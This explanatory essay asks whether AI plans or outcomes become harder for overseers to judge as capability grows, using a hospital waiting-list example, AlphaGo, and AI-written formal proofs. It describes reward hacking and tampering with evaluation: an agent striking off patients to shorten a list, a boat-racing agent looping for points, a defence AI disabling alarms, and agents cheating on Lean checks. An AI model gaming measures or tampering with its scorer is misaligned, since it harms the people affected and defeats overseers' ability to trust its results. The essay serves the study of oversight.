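# Whether plans or outcomes become harder for humans to judge as AI capability grows

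## Plans, process and outcomes, and what it means to judge them

A person who gives someone else a task can check the work by examining how it is done or by looking at the result. The same is true when the task goes to an AI system, but the system may come to know more about the task than the person who assigned it. Researchers disagree about which kind of check weakens first when that happens. They draw on research about training machine-learning systems, studies of how people supervise automation, and older fields such as medicine, where outsiders have long had to evaluate the work of experts.

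Suppose a hospital has too many patients waiting for surgery, and its managers tell an AI system to shorten the list. The system can read the referral records, change the operating-theatre timetable and write to patients. It proposes to open the theatres on Saturdays for routine hip and cataract operations, merge duplicate referrals, and write to everyone who has waited more than a year, removing anyone who doesn't reply within two weeks. The managers agree, and three months later the list is a fifth shorter.

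The hospital is the *principal*, the person or body an AI system acts for, and the system that plans and acts for it is the *agent*. A *judge* is whoever evaluates the agent's work. The managers are judges when they read the proposal, and so is a surgeon from another hospital or a second AI system that reviews it for them. One person can fill several of these roles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic program and also catches its errors. The patients fill none of these roles, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes such people from the principal because they may bear the consequences without having delegated anything.

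A *plan* is a course of action that the agent proposes before carrying it out, here the Saturday sessions, the merged referrals and the letters. The *process* is the agent's reasoning and actions that lead to the outcome. It includes every record the agent opened or closed, every letter it sent, and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts. The *outcome* is what happens in the world because of those actions: which patients have their operations, how soon, and who goes without. Managers cannot quickly check all of that, so they look at the length of the list. This length is an *outcome measure*, an observation that stands in for the outcome the principal cares about.

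How far a list and its patients can part company is visible in England, where the National Health Service (NHS) publishes figures on its waiting list for planned hospital care. The list counts pathways, each running from a referral to the start of treatment, and one patient can be on several. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, found that in May 2025 hospitals completed only 86 pathways for every 100 new referrals. The list should have grown. Between April and May it fell by 29,814, because many pathways left it without any hospital reporting them as completed. NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) gives the formula for these departures, which is a simple remainder:

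unreported removals = list at the start + new pathways − completed pathways − list at the end

In the written answer *NHS: Waiting Lists*, the health minister Karin Smyth (2026) put them at 3.18 million of the 21.8 million removals in the financial year 2025/26, about one in seven.

That remainder includes treatments recorded too late for the monthly deadline, deleted duplicates and patients who missed a first appointment, so it should not be read as a count of patients whom hospitals quietly dropped. In 2025, 113,000 of the unreported removals had a reason on file, and NHS England found that 49 per cent of these were patients starting treatment. The share was 50 per cent among the pathways that hospitals did report as completed, since a pathway also counts as complete when a doctor decides against treatment or the patient dies waiting. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart. In reply to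 Stuart Andrew (2026), the opposition's health spokesman, the Office for Statistics Regulation said that the published figures do not yet clearly distinguish patients who had treatment from patients who left the list without it. According to ministers' answers that Andrew collected, the health service was paying £33 for each pathway closed above an agreed baseline. An agent that brought in such payments by closing the records of people who still needed surgery would be *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure through behaviour that its designer did not want.

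The managers in the example are in the regulator's position. They know the list is a fifth shorter, but they cannot tell from that alone how many people have had an operation.

### What the judge inspects, and when

Whether a supervisor judges process or outcomes doesn't settle when she judges, though discussions of AI oversight often treat the two as one choice. Ought, a research organisation that has argued for supervising process, illustrates the contrast with an AI adviser on business decisions. The outcome-based adviser learns from returns and other long-term metrics, so it comes to favour decisions that look good in hindsight. The process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor who has evaluated them thoroughly with the help of AI tools. These advisers differ both in what the supervisor examines and in when she examines it. But a thorough evaluation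 of a product launch beforehand is largely an attempt to foresee its consequences, and an auditor can examine the reasoning behind a launch years after it failed.

*Ex ante approval* is permission a judge gives for a plan or action before the agent carries it out. *Ex post judgment* is the judge's evaluation once the results are known. Classifying checks by when they happen and what they examine gives four activities, which the hospital's letters to patients can illustrate.

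| What the judge inspects | Before the agent acts | After the agent has acted |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and actions | **Approving a plan.** Is it acceptable to strike off patients who do not answer a letter? | **Auditing the record.** Whom did the agent strike off, and had the letters reached them? |
| Consequences | **Forecasting its consequences.** How many people who still need surgery will fail to answer? | **Judging the results.** Who has had surgery, and who is still ill and no longer on the list? |

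A manager who signs off the proposal will usually do some approving and some forecasting together, and may not notice where one stops and the other starts. The two tasks require different abilities, and she can be good at one and poor at the other. She needs to know the hospital's rules to see that a two-week deadline breaks them, but she needs to know something about the patients to estimate how many will miss it.

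Medicine had a version of this debate long before AI. Donabedian (2005), in *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, a reprint of a 1966 paper, compared judging doctors by their patients' recovery with judging them by how they practised. Recovery and survival are concrete, and few people dispute their value, so he thought outcomes remained the "ultimate validators" of care. But they may take decades to appear, they depend on much besides the doctor, and a bad average doesn't show where the fault lies. He found judgments of practice "less stable and less final", though perhaps more relevant to whether a doctor practises medicine properly.

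He also saw that an audit is only as good as the record it relies on. At one hospital, the pathologist had reported uterine hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the womb's lining, in 60 to 65 per cent of curettages (scrapings of the lining), but an investigator put the true figure at between 5 and 8 per cent. Anyone who judged the surgeons from the file alone would have thought most of those operations were justified. When an agent writes its own log, the auditor likewise has to ask whether the log is accurate.

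Where process ends and outcome begins depends on the judge's purpose. Donabedian described care as a chain in which each end becomes a means to a further one. A full operating theatre timetable on Saturday is a result for whoever schedules the staff, but for the hospital it is a means to operations, which are a means to patients who can walk and see. Anyone who argues that "outcomes" are easy or hard to judge therefore has to specify which link they mean. In the hospital example, the outcome is what happens to the patients, and everything before that, including the state of the list, is part of the process or the measure.

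"Before" and "after" need similar care when an agent works for weeks, since a principal may receive many small requests for approval. Zhu and Cai warn that such requests can arrive after the meaningful decision. For example, an agent might ask a manager to release the first thousand letters when the wording, the deadline and the rule about silence are already in place. She would be approving the letters before they are sent, but too late to shape the policy. Approval is fully ex ante only if the judge can still change what matters.

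### When work becomes harder to judge

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats detecting inaccurate and unfair outputs as a signal detection task, in which an observer has to distinguish a signal from background noise. This suggests defining a kind of work as becoming harder to judge when a judge approves good and bad instances of it at increasingly similar rates, or needs more time and expertise to tell them apart.

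The two halves of this definition are connected. A reviewer may keep her error rate steady by spending two days on each plan instead of an hour and by consulting a surgeon and a statistician. If the hospital then refuses to pay for the extra time, her error rate will rise.

A reviewer's strictness is separate from her ability to tell good plans from bad ones. If she starts rejecting more of both, she has become more cautious, but she may be telling them apart as well as ever. A reviewer who rejects every plan never approves a bad one, but her verdicts carry no information about which plans are good.

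The labels "good" and "bad" need a standard that does not depend on the reviewer. A workable standard for plans is to call a plan bad if a fully informed judge with unlimited time would reject it based on what could be known before it began. Luck then does not affect the label, which avoids *outcome bias*, the habit of rating a decision by how it turned out.

A little arithmetic shows what a loss of discrimination costs. Let *g* be the share of plans that are good, *a* the share of good plans that the judge approves, and *b* the share of bad plans that she approves. Then

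share of approved plans that are bad = (1 − *g*)*b* / [(1 − *g*)*b* + *ga*]

Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 plans, of which 900 are good, and approves 95 per cent of the good ones, or 855. If she also approves 40 per cent of the bad ones, 40 of the 895 plans she approves are bad, about 4.5 per cent. If she approves 80 per cent of the bad ones, the share is 80 out of 935, about 8.6 per cent. If she approves 95 per cent of the bad ones, the same rate as for good ones, the share is 10 per cent, which is what the hospital would get by approving every plan unread. The formula gives every plan equal weight regardless of how much damage it does, so a low percentage is little reassurance if the few bad plans approved are the ones that remove sick people from the list.

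A judge's two rates might converge because monitoring fails. Gaube and colleagues say that successful monitoring requires the relevant information to be available, and the judge to notice it and interpret it correctly. In the hospital, each of these can fail on its own. The proposal may leave out how many addresses on file are old, or give that number in an appendix that nobody reads. A manager may also read the number but fail to see that a patient who has moved will look just like one who no longer wants the operation. A more capable agent could affect any of the three requirements, and a remedy for one, such as a longer and more detailed proposal, may make another worse.

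### What changes when capability grows

The hospital brings in an agent because it expects the agent to produce better schedules than its managers can, and then asks the managers to check its schedules. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that the people who oversee such a system are the ones whose imperfections it is meant to overcome. Whether the managers' judgments get worse as the agent gets better depends on what else changes at the same time.

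This section treats the task, the agent and the judge's tools separately because in practice all three tend to change together. A hospital that trusts its agent with one surgical list this year may give it a whole region's lists next year, and buy its managers a program that summarises proposals. If the managers then approve more bad plans than before, the cause may be the larger task, the agent's more intricate plans or a misleading summary, and comparing the two years would not show which. Zhu and Cai further distinguish an agent's underlying model from its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and permissions. They also separate three claims that people make when they call a system better: that it chooses its actions more competently, that it can take more kinds of action, and that its principal has better means of authorising, verifying and reversing what it does. Giving the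 hospital's agent access to patients' letters is an improvement of the second kind only, since it gives a judge much more to check without making the model more competent. A fair test of whether capability makes work harder to judge would change only the model and keep the task and the judge's tools fixed. A separate test would be needed to find out whether AI help for judges, the aim of research on *scalable oversight*, can offset any added difficulty.

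A record of how often things went wrong is weak evidence about judging unless somebody also knows how many of the plans were bad to begin with. Suppose a new agent produces good plans 98 per cent of the time instead of 90, but its rare bad plans are so plausible that the judge approves 80 per cent of them instead of 40. If she still approves 95 per cent of good plans, the formula gives a fall in the bad share of approved plans from 4.5 per cent to about 1.7. The hospital is better off on this count, even though its judge has become much worse at catching bad plans. Now suppose the judge is as she was at the start, but the original agent gets a task so hard that only 70 per cent of its plans are good. The bad share rises to about 15 per cent, although she tells good plans from bad as well as before.

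There are two rival positions on which check weakens first. One is that results stay easier to assess than superhuman reasoning, so managers who could no longer follow the agent's scheduling could still find out whether patients had their operations. People who hold this position think principals should judge capable agents mainly by what they achieve.

Some groups, including Ought, think that judging an AI agent by its results becomes unsafe as its capability grows, because the agent can game the results and because some results arrive too late to help or cannot be undone. They want principals to rely on checking how the agent works and what it proposes to do.

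## The argument that results stay easier to judge than superhuman reasoning

People who cannot follow a specialist's thinking can often tell whether the specialist has helped them. The case for judging highly capable AI agents by their results extends this observation to them in four steps:

1. The principal cares about results, and values plans and reasoning only as means to them.
2. Results show themselves in terms that the principal already understands, however capable the agent is.
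3. Superhuman reasoning does not.
4. So the principal should rest judgment of a highly capable agent on its results.

### What each premise needs

The first premise is true only if "results" covers everything the principal cares about. Hospital managers want patients to have their operations, but they would also object if the agent read confidential records it didn't need, even if every patient recovered. A defender of the premise can reply that a breach of confidentiality is itself a bad result. This saves the first premise but weakens the second, because nobody will discover the breach by looking at how patients are doing. Someone has to check the record of what the agent opened. Broadening "results" in this way adds things that the principal can see only by inspecting the process.

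The second premise holds only if the principal has an idea of success that does not depend on the agent's expertise, and a way to observe whether the agent has succeeded. A cataract patient has both, since she knows what seeing well is like and notices when she does. The managers share her idea of success but cannot experience her vision directly. In diplomacy or moral philosophy, even the idea of success may be missing. A minister who asks an agent for a good treaty can see that the other side has signed, but may have no settled view of what would make the terms good.

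Games do not have this difficulty. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contrasts Atari games, which come with a score, with tasks such as running a business, which have no ready-made reward function. Anyone could count AlphaGo's wins at Go, but somebody has to decide what to count before judging a hospital's results. The second premise must also hold for harder jobs, since principals tend to give these to better agents. The results of harder jobs may be less familiar than those of easy ones.

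The third premise can mean that the agent's reasoning is too long for anyone to read, or that it relies on ideas no human has. More time and reviewers would help with length, but perhaps not with unfamiliar ideas. People who think checking is easier than producing maintain that a judge can check a plan without retracing how the agent found it. If they are right, the premise matters less either way.

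The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that people will still be able to tell good results from bad ones after they can no longer tell good plans from bad ones. Results may instead become harder to judge along with the reasoning.

### Work that clients could not have planned

The best support for the second premise comes from ordinary life. A patient with a kidney stone can tell that her pain has gone without knowing any pharmacology. She could tell just as well if the painkiller came from an AI system and no pharmacologist understood its chemistry. Nobody is better placed to judge whether the pain has gone, though she cannot feel whether the stone has passed or whether the drug is harming her liver.

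Clients have long judged work by its results when they could not have done the work themselves. In 1961 President Kennedy asked for a crew to land on the Moon and return safely. He could not have designed the rocket, but in 1969 anyone with a television could see that the astronauts had arrived. The makers of the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 likewise gave regulators trial results as well as theory. The trials compared infections among people who had received the vaccine and people who had received a placebo. They required thousands of volunteers and a staff of statisticians, so regulators could see the result only because an institution for producing such evidence already existed.

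A sceptic can explain much of this success without the second premise. Many clients could have done the work themselves but lacked the time. Others buy a standard product, such as a simple will, that lawyers have drafted thousands of times. And where clients are ignorant, other experts often check the work for them. A patient may credit a useless pill with her recovery, but other doctors have some idea which treatments could work. So some of what looks like clients judging results may be experts they never meet judging the process. An agent more capable than every human expert would have no human peers to check its work in this way, though other AI systems might.

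Suppose the owner of a plumbing firm pays a programmer to build an app for her customer records, and the app turns out slow and full of faults. She can see that without knowing how to program. But she has already paid, she cannot tell which other programmer would do better, and she cannot afford to commission five apps and keep the best. If the app had only been mediocre, she might never have found out how much better a good one would have been. It is harder for her to judge whether she chose the right programmer or got the best app for her money than to judge whether the app works.

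The sceptic's examples make past delegation weaker evidence about superhuman agents. They don't weaken the case of the kidney patient, who could judge the result without relying on an expert. But she could do so only because she wanted the result herself and it occurred in her own body.

Some proposals for training AI agents try to build on that position. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, an essay critical of one such proposal, quotes its examples. If a user asked an agent to improve her fitness, its reward would depend on some combination of her heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. For a user learning Spanish, the reward could come from exam results. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and the system would use those reports to adjust which measurements count and how they combine. The measurements give the agent frequent feedback, and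 the user's reports are meant to correct the measurements when they don't reflect what she wanted.

The correction depends on what the user can notice. She will know whether she climbs the stairs more easily, and she may learn from a conversation in Madrid that her exam marks overstate her ability. Hospital managers have no such experience. If the agent asked how satisfied they were, they would probably check the length of the list before answering, so their answer would repeat the measurement it was supposed to correct.

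### Refusing what the judge does not understand

A judge who cannot follow a plan can reject it rather than judge it by its results. A reader suggested this in comments on an essay about reward design by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. The essay discussed actions whose effects may take decades to appear. Training cannot wait that long, so Christiano proposed that the judge reward an action according to the consequences she expects. He accepted that this makes the agent's competence depend on hers.

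The reader asked why a judge should not simply give a low rating to any action whose rationale she could not understand. At first the agent would do no better than its judge, but researchers could later use AI to strengthen the judge. Alternatively, the agent could submit an explanation with each action.

Christiano replied with a hypothetical action, X, that has good consequences in practice for reasons that are very hard to discover. He found it plausible that people rely on many such regularities when they act intelligently. A judge who refuses whatever she does not understand can never allow X. Making her more capable may not solve the problem until the agent is much more capable too. By then there will be more sophisticated actions, Y, that work for reasons even the stronger judge does not understand, so she will still refuse useful actions.

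He did not think explanations would solve this problem. A judge sometimes needs help seeing why an action is bad, and an explanation that argues for the action does not provide it. The agent may also rely on complicated patterns in its training data that no short explanation could convey.

The reader then asked why, if X works, the judge cannot see that it works and approve it for that reason, which is close to the second premise. Christiano objected that an action can look good even when the agent knows it was not. His example was an AI system that defends a computer network. If the owner rewards the system whenever she sees no sign of an attack, it can earn the same reward by disabling her alarms as by keeping attackers out. He added that nobody can neatly divide actions into those they understand and those they do not, because almost any action has many consequences of both kinds.

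This exchange only partly supports judging by results. Christiano gave a reason to think that refusal has serious drawbacks, particularly for a developer whose competitors do not refuse, but no reason to think that results are enough. He wanted a judge who could find out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is, and he treated that as an unsolved problem. He conceded that people constantly rely on similar things having worked before, and that a judge who stopped doing so would lose a good deal.

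Some people still defend refusal because it withholds approval from bad plans as well as good ones. On the podcast AXRP (2025), Daniel Filan and his guest discussed a training method in which later rewards do not encourage the earlier steps that led to them. A step is encouraged only if the overseer approves of it when the agent takes it. If the overseer does not understand how a step would lead to reward hacking, that step by default gets no encouragement. Christiano's X would presumably get none either, unless the overseer had another reason to expect good from it.

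How much is lost by refusing a plan depends on what the judge could do instead. Suppose the hospital's agent proposes moving one surgeon's sessions from Tuesday to Thursday and predicts fewer cancelled operations, but nobody can work out why. The managers could try the change for two months, count the cancellations, and move the sessions back with little lost if it did not help. Trying a plan that nobody understands can therefore be safer than trying one that everybody understands. The rule that strikes off patients who do not answer a letter is easy to understand, but a two-month trial of it could leave a sick person without an operation and the managers unaware that this had happened.

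### Delegation by checkable parts

A non-expert who doubts that she can judge a large job as a whole may still be able to delegate it if she can split it into parts and tell whether the agent has completed each one. The owner of the plumbing firm could have asked for an app that finds any customer by surname within a second, keeps its records when the phone loses its signal, and prints an invoice with the right tax. She could test each of these in an afternoon without reading any code, and pay for each one as it passed.

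But somebody has to write the list of parts. The owner may not know to ask for backups, or for protection against a stranger who guesses her password, and an app can pass all her tests without either. She could hire a second programmer to write a better list, but then she would have to judge a list she could not have written herself. Parts that pass their own tests can also fail when combined. For example, a fast search may read an old copy of the records and return customers' old addresses. Splitting the job shifts the need for expertise to choosing the parts and making sure they fit together. The remaining problem is often smaller than the original one, since a list of tests is shorter than a program.

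The hospital's plan divides fairly naturally into parts. The managers can check the Saturday sessions by counting the sessions held and the operations performed. For the merged referrals, a clerk can draw a hundred pairs at random and look up whether each pair concerned the same patient and the same complaint. The letters look just as easy to check, since the managers can confirm that the agent posted them, waited two weeks, and closed only the records of people who had not replied.

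All of this can be in order even if the agent has removed patients who still need surgery. The managers wanted to remove people who no longer needed it, but they have checked only that the agent removed people who did not answer. Suppose it closed 800 such records, and staff telephone a random hundred of these patients to find out what happened to them. Thirty still want their operation, thirty do not, and forty cannot be reached.

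If none of the forty wants surgery, the share wrongly removed is 30 per cent, or about 240 of the 800. If all of them do, it is 70 per cent, or about 560. The missing answers alone produce that range, before any allowance for sampling error, and telephoning more patients would not narrow it much if the same proportion failed to pick up. The patients hardest to reach by telephone may well be those who missed the letter, in which case the check is weakest for the people the rule was most likely to harm.

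A manager can read the length of the list in a few seconds. Finding out about patients' health takes staff, phone calls and, for a new hip, months of waiting to see how well the patient walks. Splitting the job has still helped, because the managers now know that they can check Saturday surgery and merged referrals cheaply and should spend their money on checking the closed records. For the closed records, the second premise is true of the patients but largely false of the managers, who are judging the agent.

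The argument for judging by results therefore holds for some tasks and some principals. It holds when:

1. The result is visible: the principal can observe the outcome she cares about, or a measure that follows it closely.
2. The result is prompt: it appears soon enough for her judgment to affect what the agent does next.
3. The result is attributable to the agent: she can tell what the agent's actions contributed to it.
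4. The evidence of the result is outside the agent's influence: the agent cannot alter what she observes except by changing the outcome itself.
5. The result is correctable: if it is bad, she can undo it or make it good at a cost she can bear.

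## Why superhuman game-playing systems mislead about judging outcomes

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game placed a stone in a largely open area on the right of the board. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo, and Lee resigned. Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

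A panel of professionals asked to approve each move beforehand might well have refused this one, but anyone could see at the end of the game that AlphaGo had won. The game is therefore an especially strong example for people who favour judging by results.

Experts understood the move better than the story suggests. Filan, the podcast host, follows computer Go and reviewed the footage. Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo played the move, and when he returned he thought about it for a long time rather than treating it as a blunder. The commentators called it unusual but seemed to understand roughly its purpose. Fan Hui, the European champion, whom AlphaGo had beaten five games to nil the previous October, found the move odd at first and then beautiful. Strong players were revising their opinion by looking at the board, before most of the game had been played.

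The win also didn't prove that Move 37 was good, because the game had 211 moves and a player can win in spite of a bad one. AlphaGo won the fifth game after playing what the commentator Michael Redmond considered a mistake at move 48, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). Better evidence for Move 37 came later, when stronger programs analysed the position and rated it the correct move. Filan adds that these programs do not rate all of AlphaGo's strange moves as correct. Someone who judged the moves only by who won would have rated the good and bad ones equally.

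### What made the result a sound verdict

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA*, a paper on training agents, that Move 37 could be both baffling and good because Go's reward is perfectly specified. The reward is the score that training pushes an agent to increase. In Go it records whether the agent won, which is all anyone wanted from the agent. When the reward might be wrong, an agent that scores highly with a strategy nobody understands may have found something good that people had missed, or it may have reached unfamiliar situations where the reward no longer matches what people want. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason to assume that humans can tell which has happened. Their own training method would give up some moves like Move 37.

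Suppose that of every 100 plans that seem strange to people, one is a real discovery, three exploit a flaw in the measure, and all four of these get top scores. A judge who trusts top scores will be wrong about three of the four. Go has no such flaw, so only the discovery would get a top score. Six features of the game contribute to this, and most of them weaken or disappear when an agent runs a hospital list, a company or a policy.

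Go players agree on an exact goal before they start. AlphaGo's match used Chinese rules and gave White 7.5 points for moving second, with the half point making a draw all but impossible. A narrow win counts as much as a wide one, and AlphaGo played to maximise its probability of winning, so it would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by twenty. This made some of its late moves look slack to commentators. Outside games, people often lack such an exact goal. In a hospital the margin matters, and so does who is still waiting and how much pain they are in. A company's owners may disagree about whether a good year was worth the loss of a supplier, and voters disagree about what a housing policy is for. Even in Go, the goal is exact only if everyone accepts the same rules. In the final of the 29th LG Cup, an international tournament,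 new Korean rules led to several interruptions. The Chinese player Ke Jie withdrew from the deciding game in protest at the timing of a referee's intervention, and the Chinese Go association refused to recognise the result.

The result also arrives quickly, and nothing that happens later can change it. Google expected each game to last four to five hours. By contrast, a hip operation takes months to judge. A company can report record profits from a product that starts to injure its customers five years later, and a change to pensions may take decades to reach the people it affects. Whoever judges these outcomes has to choose when to do so, and might reach a different verdict on a different date.

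A third feature is the closed set of moves. At each turn a player may place one stone on an empty point, with a few exceptions, or pass. Hassabis puts the number of possible positions at 10^170, which leaves plenty of room for surprise, but even the most surprising move in the match was one stone on one point. By contrast, the hospital's agent can word a letter in any way and send it to anyone on the list. Nobody has written down everything the agent might do, so nobody has checked that the length of the list is a sensible score for all of those actions. An agent running a company can sign contracts and hire other firms. The people affected by a policy also act. Landlords respond to a rent cap, for example, and the agent may respond to them.

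AlphaGo could not tamper with the scoring either. Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, placed its stones for it, and the program could not move Lee's stones or alter the count. By contrast, the hospital's agent edits the list whose length the managers read. Similarly, a company's agent may draft the accounts, and a ministry often collects the statistics on its own policy.

Losing a game of Go does little harm. AlphaGo had played hundreds of thousands of games against itself before it played Lee, and losing those games harmed nobody. Losing the match to Lee would have embarrassed Google somewhat and cost it a million dollars in prize money. Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that games let researchers practise many times in a setting that is "serious, but not serious". A hospital cannot try a thousand ways of striking off patients to learn which does the least harm, and a company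 cannot go bankrupt repeatedly to learn which strategies fail. A government that tests a banking rule on the whole country has to deal with the results.

Finally, anyone can replay a position. A player can set up the board as it stood before Move 37, try another move, and have a strong program play out both versions. This made it possible to judge the move separately from the game. The managers cannot return the hospital to the day before the letters went out, so they cannot directly compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. A company comes closer when it charges different prices in two similar towns, but it cannot try both merging with a rival and staying independent, just as a country cannot try both raising its retirement age and leaving it alone.

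The features also support one another. AlphaGo could place only one stone at a time and could not tamper with the score, so any strategy that won, however obscure, had to win by playing Go. If an agent can tamper with the score, its obscure strategy may be to do that, and a judge who cannot follow the strategy will not detect the tampering by looking at the score.

### Good scores for bad play

Even in a game, the score can be an unreliable measure of success. Most people would say the aim of *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing computer game, is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on those points. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed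 into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without needing to finish the course.

This agent did not tamper with anything. The moves were closed, the result came within minutes, and the score was an accurate count of the points. Only the first feature was missing, because OpenAI had assumed that the points would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Google DeepMind (2020) explains the failure as a side effect of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". This means that the designer gives every position *s* a value Φ(*s*) and rewards the agent, leaving aside any discount for later rewards, by the difference each time it moves:

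reward for moving from *s* to *s′* = Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

If Φ measures progress around the track, a boat gains reward as it moves forward and loses the same amount as it drifts back. Over a full circle, the gains and losses cancel, so the boat gets no net reward for circling.

Writing the formula requires knowing what counts as progress. That is easy in a boat race, and a defender of judging by results can fairly say that the outcome was easy to judge too, since anyone who watched the boat for a minute, instead of reading the score, would have seen that it was not racing. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the behaviour. The hospital's managers would find the outcome harder to judge, because no screen shows them all their patients. If the agent raised its score by, say, closing and reopening the same referrals, they would see a large number of completed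 cases.

A judge can draw too much from a score even when it is exactly right. After AlphaGo's third straight win, two analysts of the match concluded that it was simply stronger than any known human player, but it lost the next day. Commentators had begun to think Lee's position was hopeless when he played move 78. One top professional called it a "divine move" and said he had not foreseen it at all. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, the same as for Move 37. AlphaGo replied badly while estimating its chance of winning at about 70 per cent. Several moves later that estimate collapsed, and AlphaGo played a run of very poor moves before resigning after move 180.

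Other researchers have since searched deliberately for such weaknesses, so the evidence no longer rests on one loss to a great player, which might have been bad luck. They trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program far stronger than any professional. These programs won nearly all their games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat them. In the best-known attack, the opponent leads KataGo into building a ring of connected stones and then surrounds it. KataGo does not react until it is too late to save the ring. People have learned to use this attack themselves. Developers responded by training on positions from the attacks, and researchers tried other defences. These helped against known attacks, but newly trained opponents also beat the defended programs.

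KataGo's winning record was accurate, but it came from games against opponents who were trying to play good Go, so it could not show what would happen against one that played badly in a way that exploited KataGo's weaknesses. A judge who trusts a deployed agent because of its record likewise assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. A hospital's agent might rank referrals sensibly for two years, until a few clinics discover which phrases move their patients to the top. Unlike Go players, who can see when they have lost, the hospital's managers may not notice that the rankings have become unreliable.

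### Proofs that a computer can check

Some mathematical work resembles a game and some does not, often on the same problem. A mathematician can write a proof in prose and formulas for other mathematicians to read, or in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), by the company noze, explains that the check compares the proof with the theorem as stated, regardless of whether a person or an AI system wrote it. It discusses ten results that OpenAI published in August with formal proofs. Although noze did not claim to be qualified to assess the mathematics, it could still explain how the proofs were guaranteed.

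A Lean proof shares most of the features that made Go a sound test. The theorem defines the goal, only certain steps are valid, a failed attempt uses up only computing time, and anyone can rerun the check. Checking can also be quick. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the company's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents reached the result in about 88 hours, and translating the proof into Lean and verifying it took another 17.

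Proofs in prose depend on expert readers, who can be slow and uncertain. In February, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, after specialists reviewed the answers, the company thought at least five were probably right, but the specialists judged that one answer it had been confident about was wrong. Unlike a lost game, a failed proof can look correct until someone finds the step that does not follow.

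On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and reported that the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. OpenAI warned that the level of verification varied and that proofs without a formal check might contain errors, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

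The first corrections came within a day, on 7 October, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, leaving 719, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42 per cent of the main results had a formal version at that point. The rest are close to the case that people who distrust judging by results have in mind, because a model can write an argument in hours that specialists may need months to check, and the number of specialists does not grow with the number of manuscripts.

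Even a formal proof leaves more for people to judge than a finished game of Go does. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows, but someone still has to check that it is the theorem people wanted. The write-up and Lean files for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof made a narrower claim than the company had first announced, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. A reader needs to understand fluid equations to notice a difference like that. Lean also does not establish that a result is new or important. Mathematicians who examined a result from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model found it less novel than it first appeared because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, Scientific American reported. A valid proof does not show how the model found it. OpenAI said that a single agent had produced nearly every paper in the October release from a single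 prompt. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating such claims as unverified until other people could use the model and replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

The scorer needs protecting here too, because an agent that can change the statement of a theorem, or the software that checks its proof, is in much the same position as the hospital's agent with its list. The Next Web reported that DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean, and that 14 per cent of the agents cheated although DeepMind had told them not to.

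### Giving other work the features of a game

Judging by results still works where the features are present. A mathematician with a correct theorem statement and a trustworthy Lean check can accept a proof that no human could have found, without following it first. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues address language models' unreliable reasoning by having the models write formal proofs, so that a wrong proof fails the check. The unreliability then matters much less, even though the models reason no better than before.

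Hassabis sees AlphaGo's methods in use well beyond board games, and his examples help show where those methods work. AlphaProof, which was trained on formal mathematical statements, and a second system for geometry together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaEvolve, which searches for better computer programs, found a new way to multiply matrices, the tables of numbers on which neural networks run. A sceptic can check this method without understanding how AlphaEvolve found it, by working through the algebra to confirm that it gives the right answer and counting the operations to see whether it saves any.

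People can sometimes supply the missing features themselves. Before opening the theatres on Saturdays, the hospital's managers could give the agent last year's referrals, staff rosters and theatre hours, and ask it to schedule that year again. They could set a written goal, such as the most operations within contracted hours without any patient waiting longer than they did last year. A program the agent cannot alter would count the results. The managers could rerun the same year with twenty other timetables, and no patient would lose an operation because of a bad one. If a timetable that nobody understood kept scoring best, the managers would have a good reason to try it for a month.

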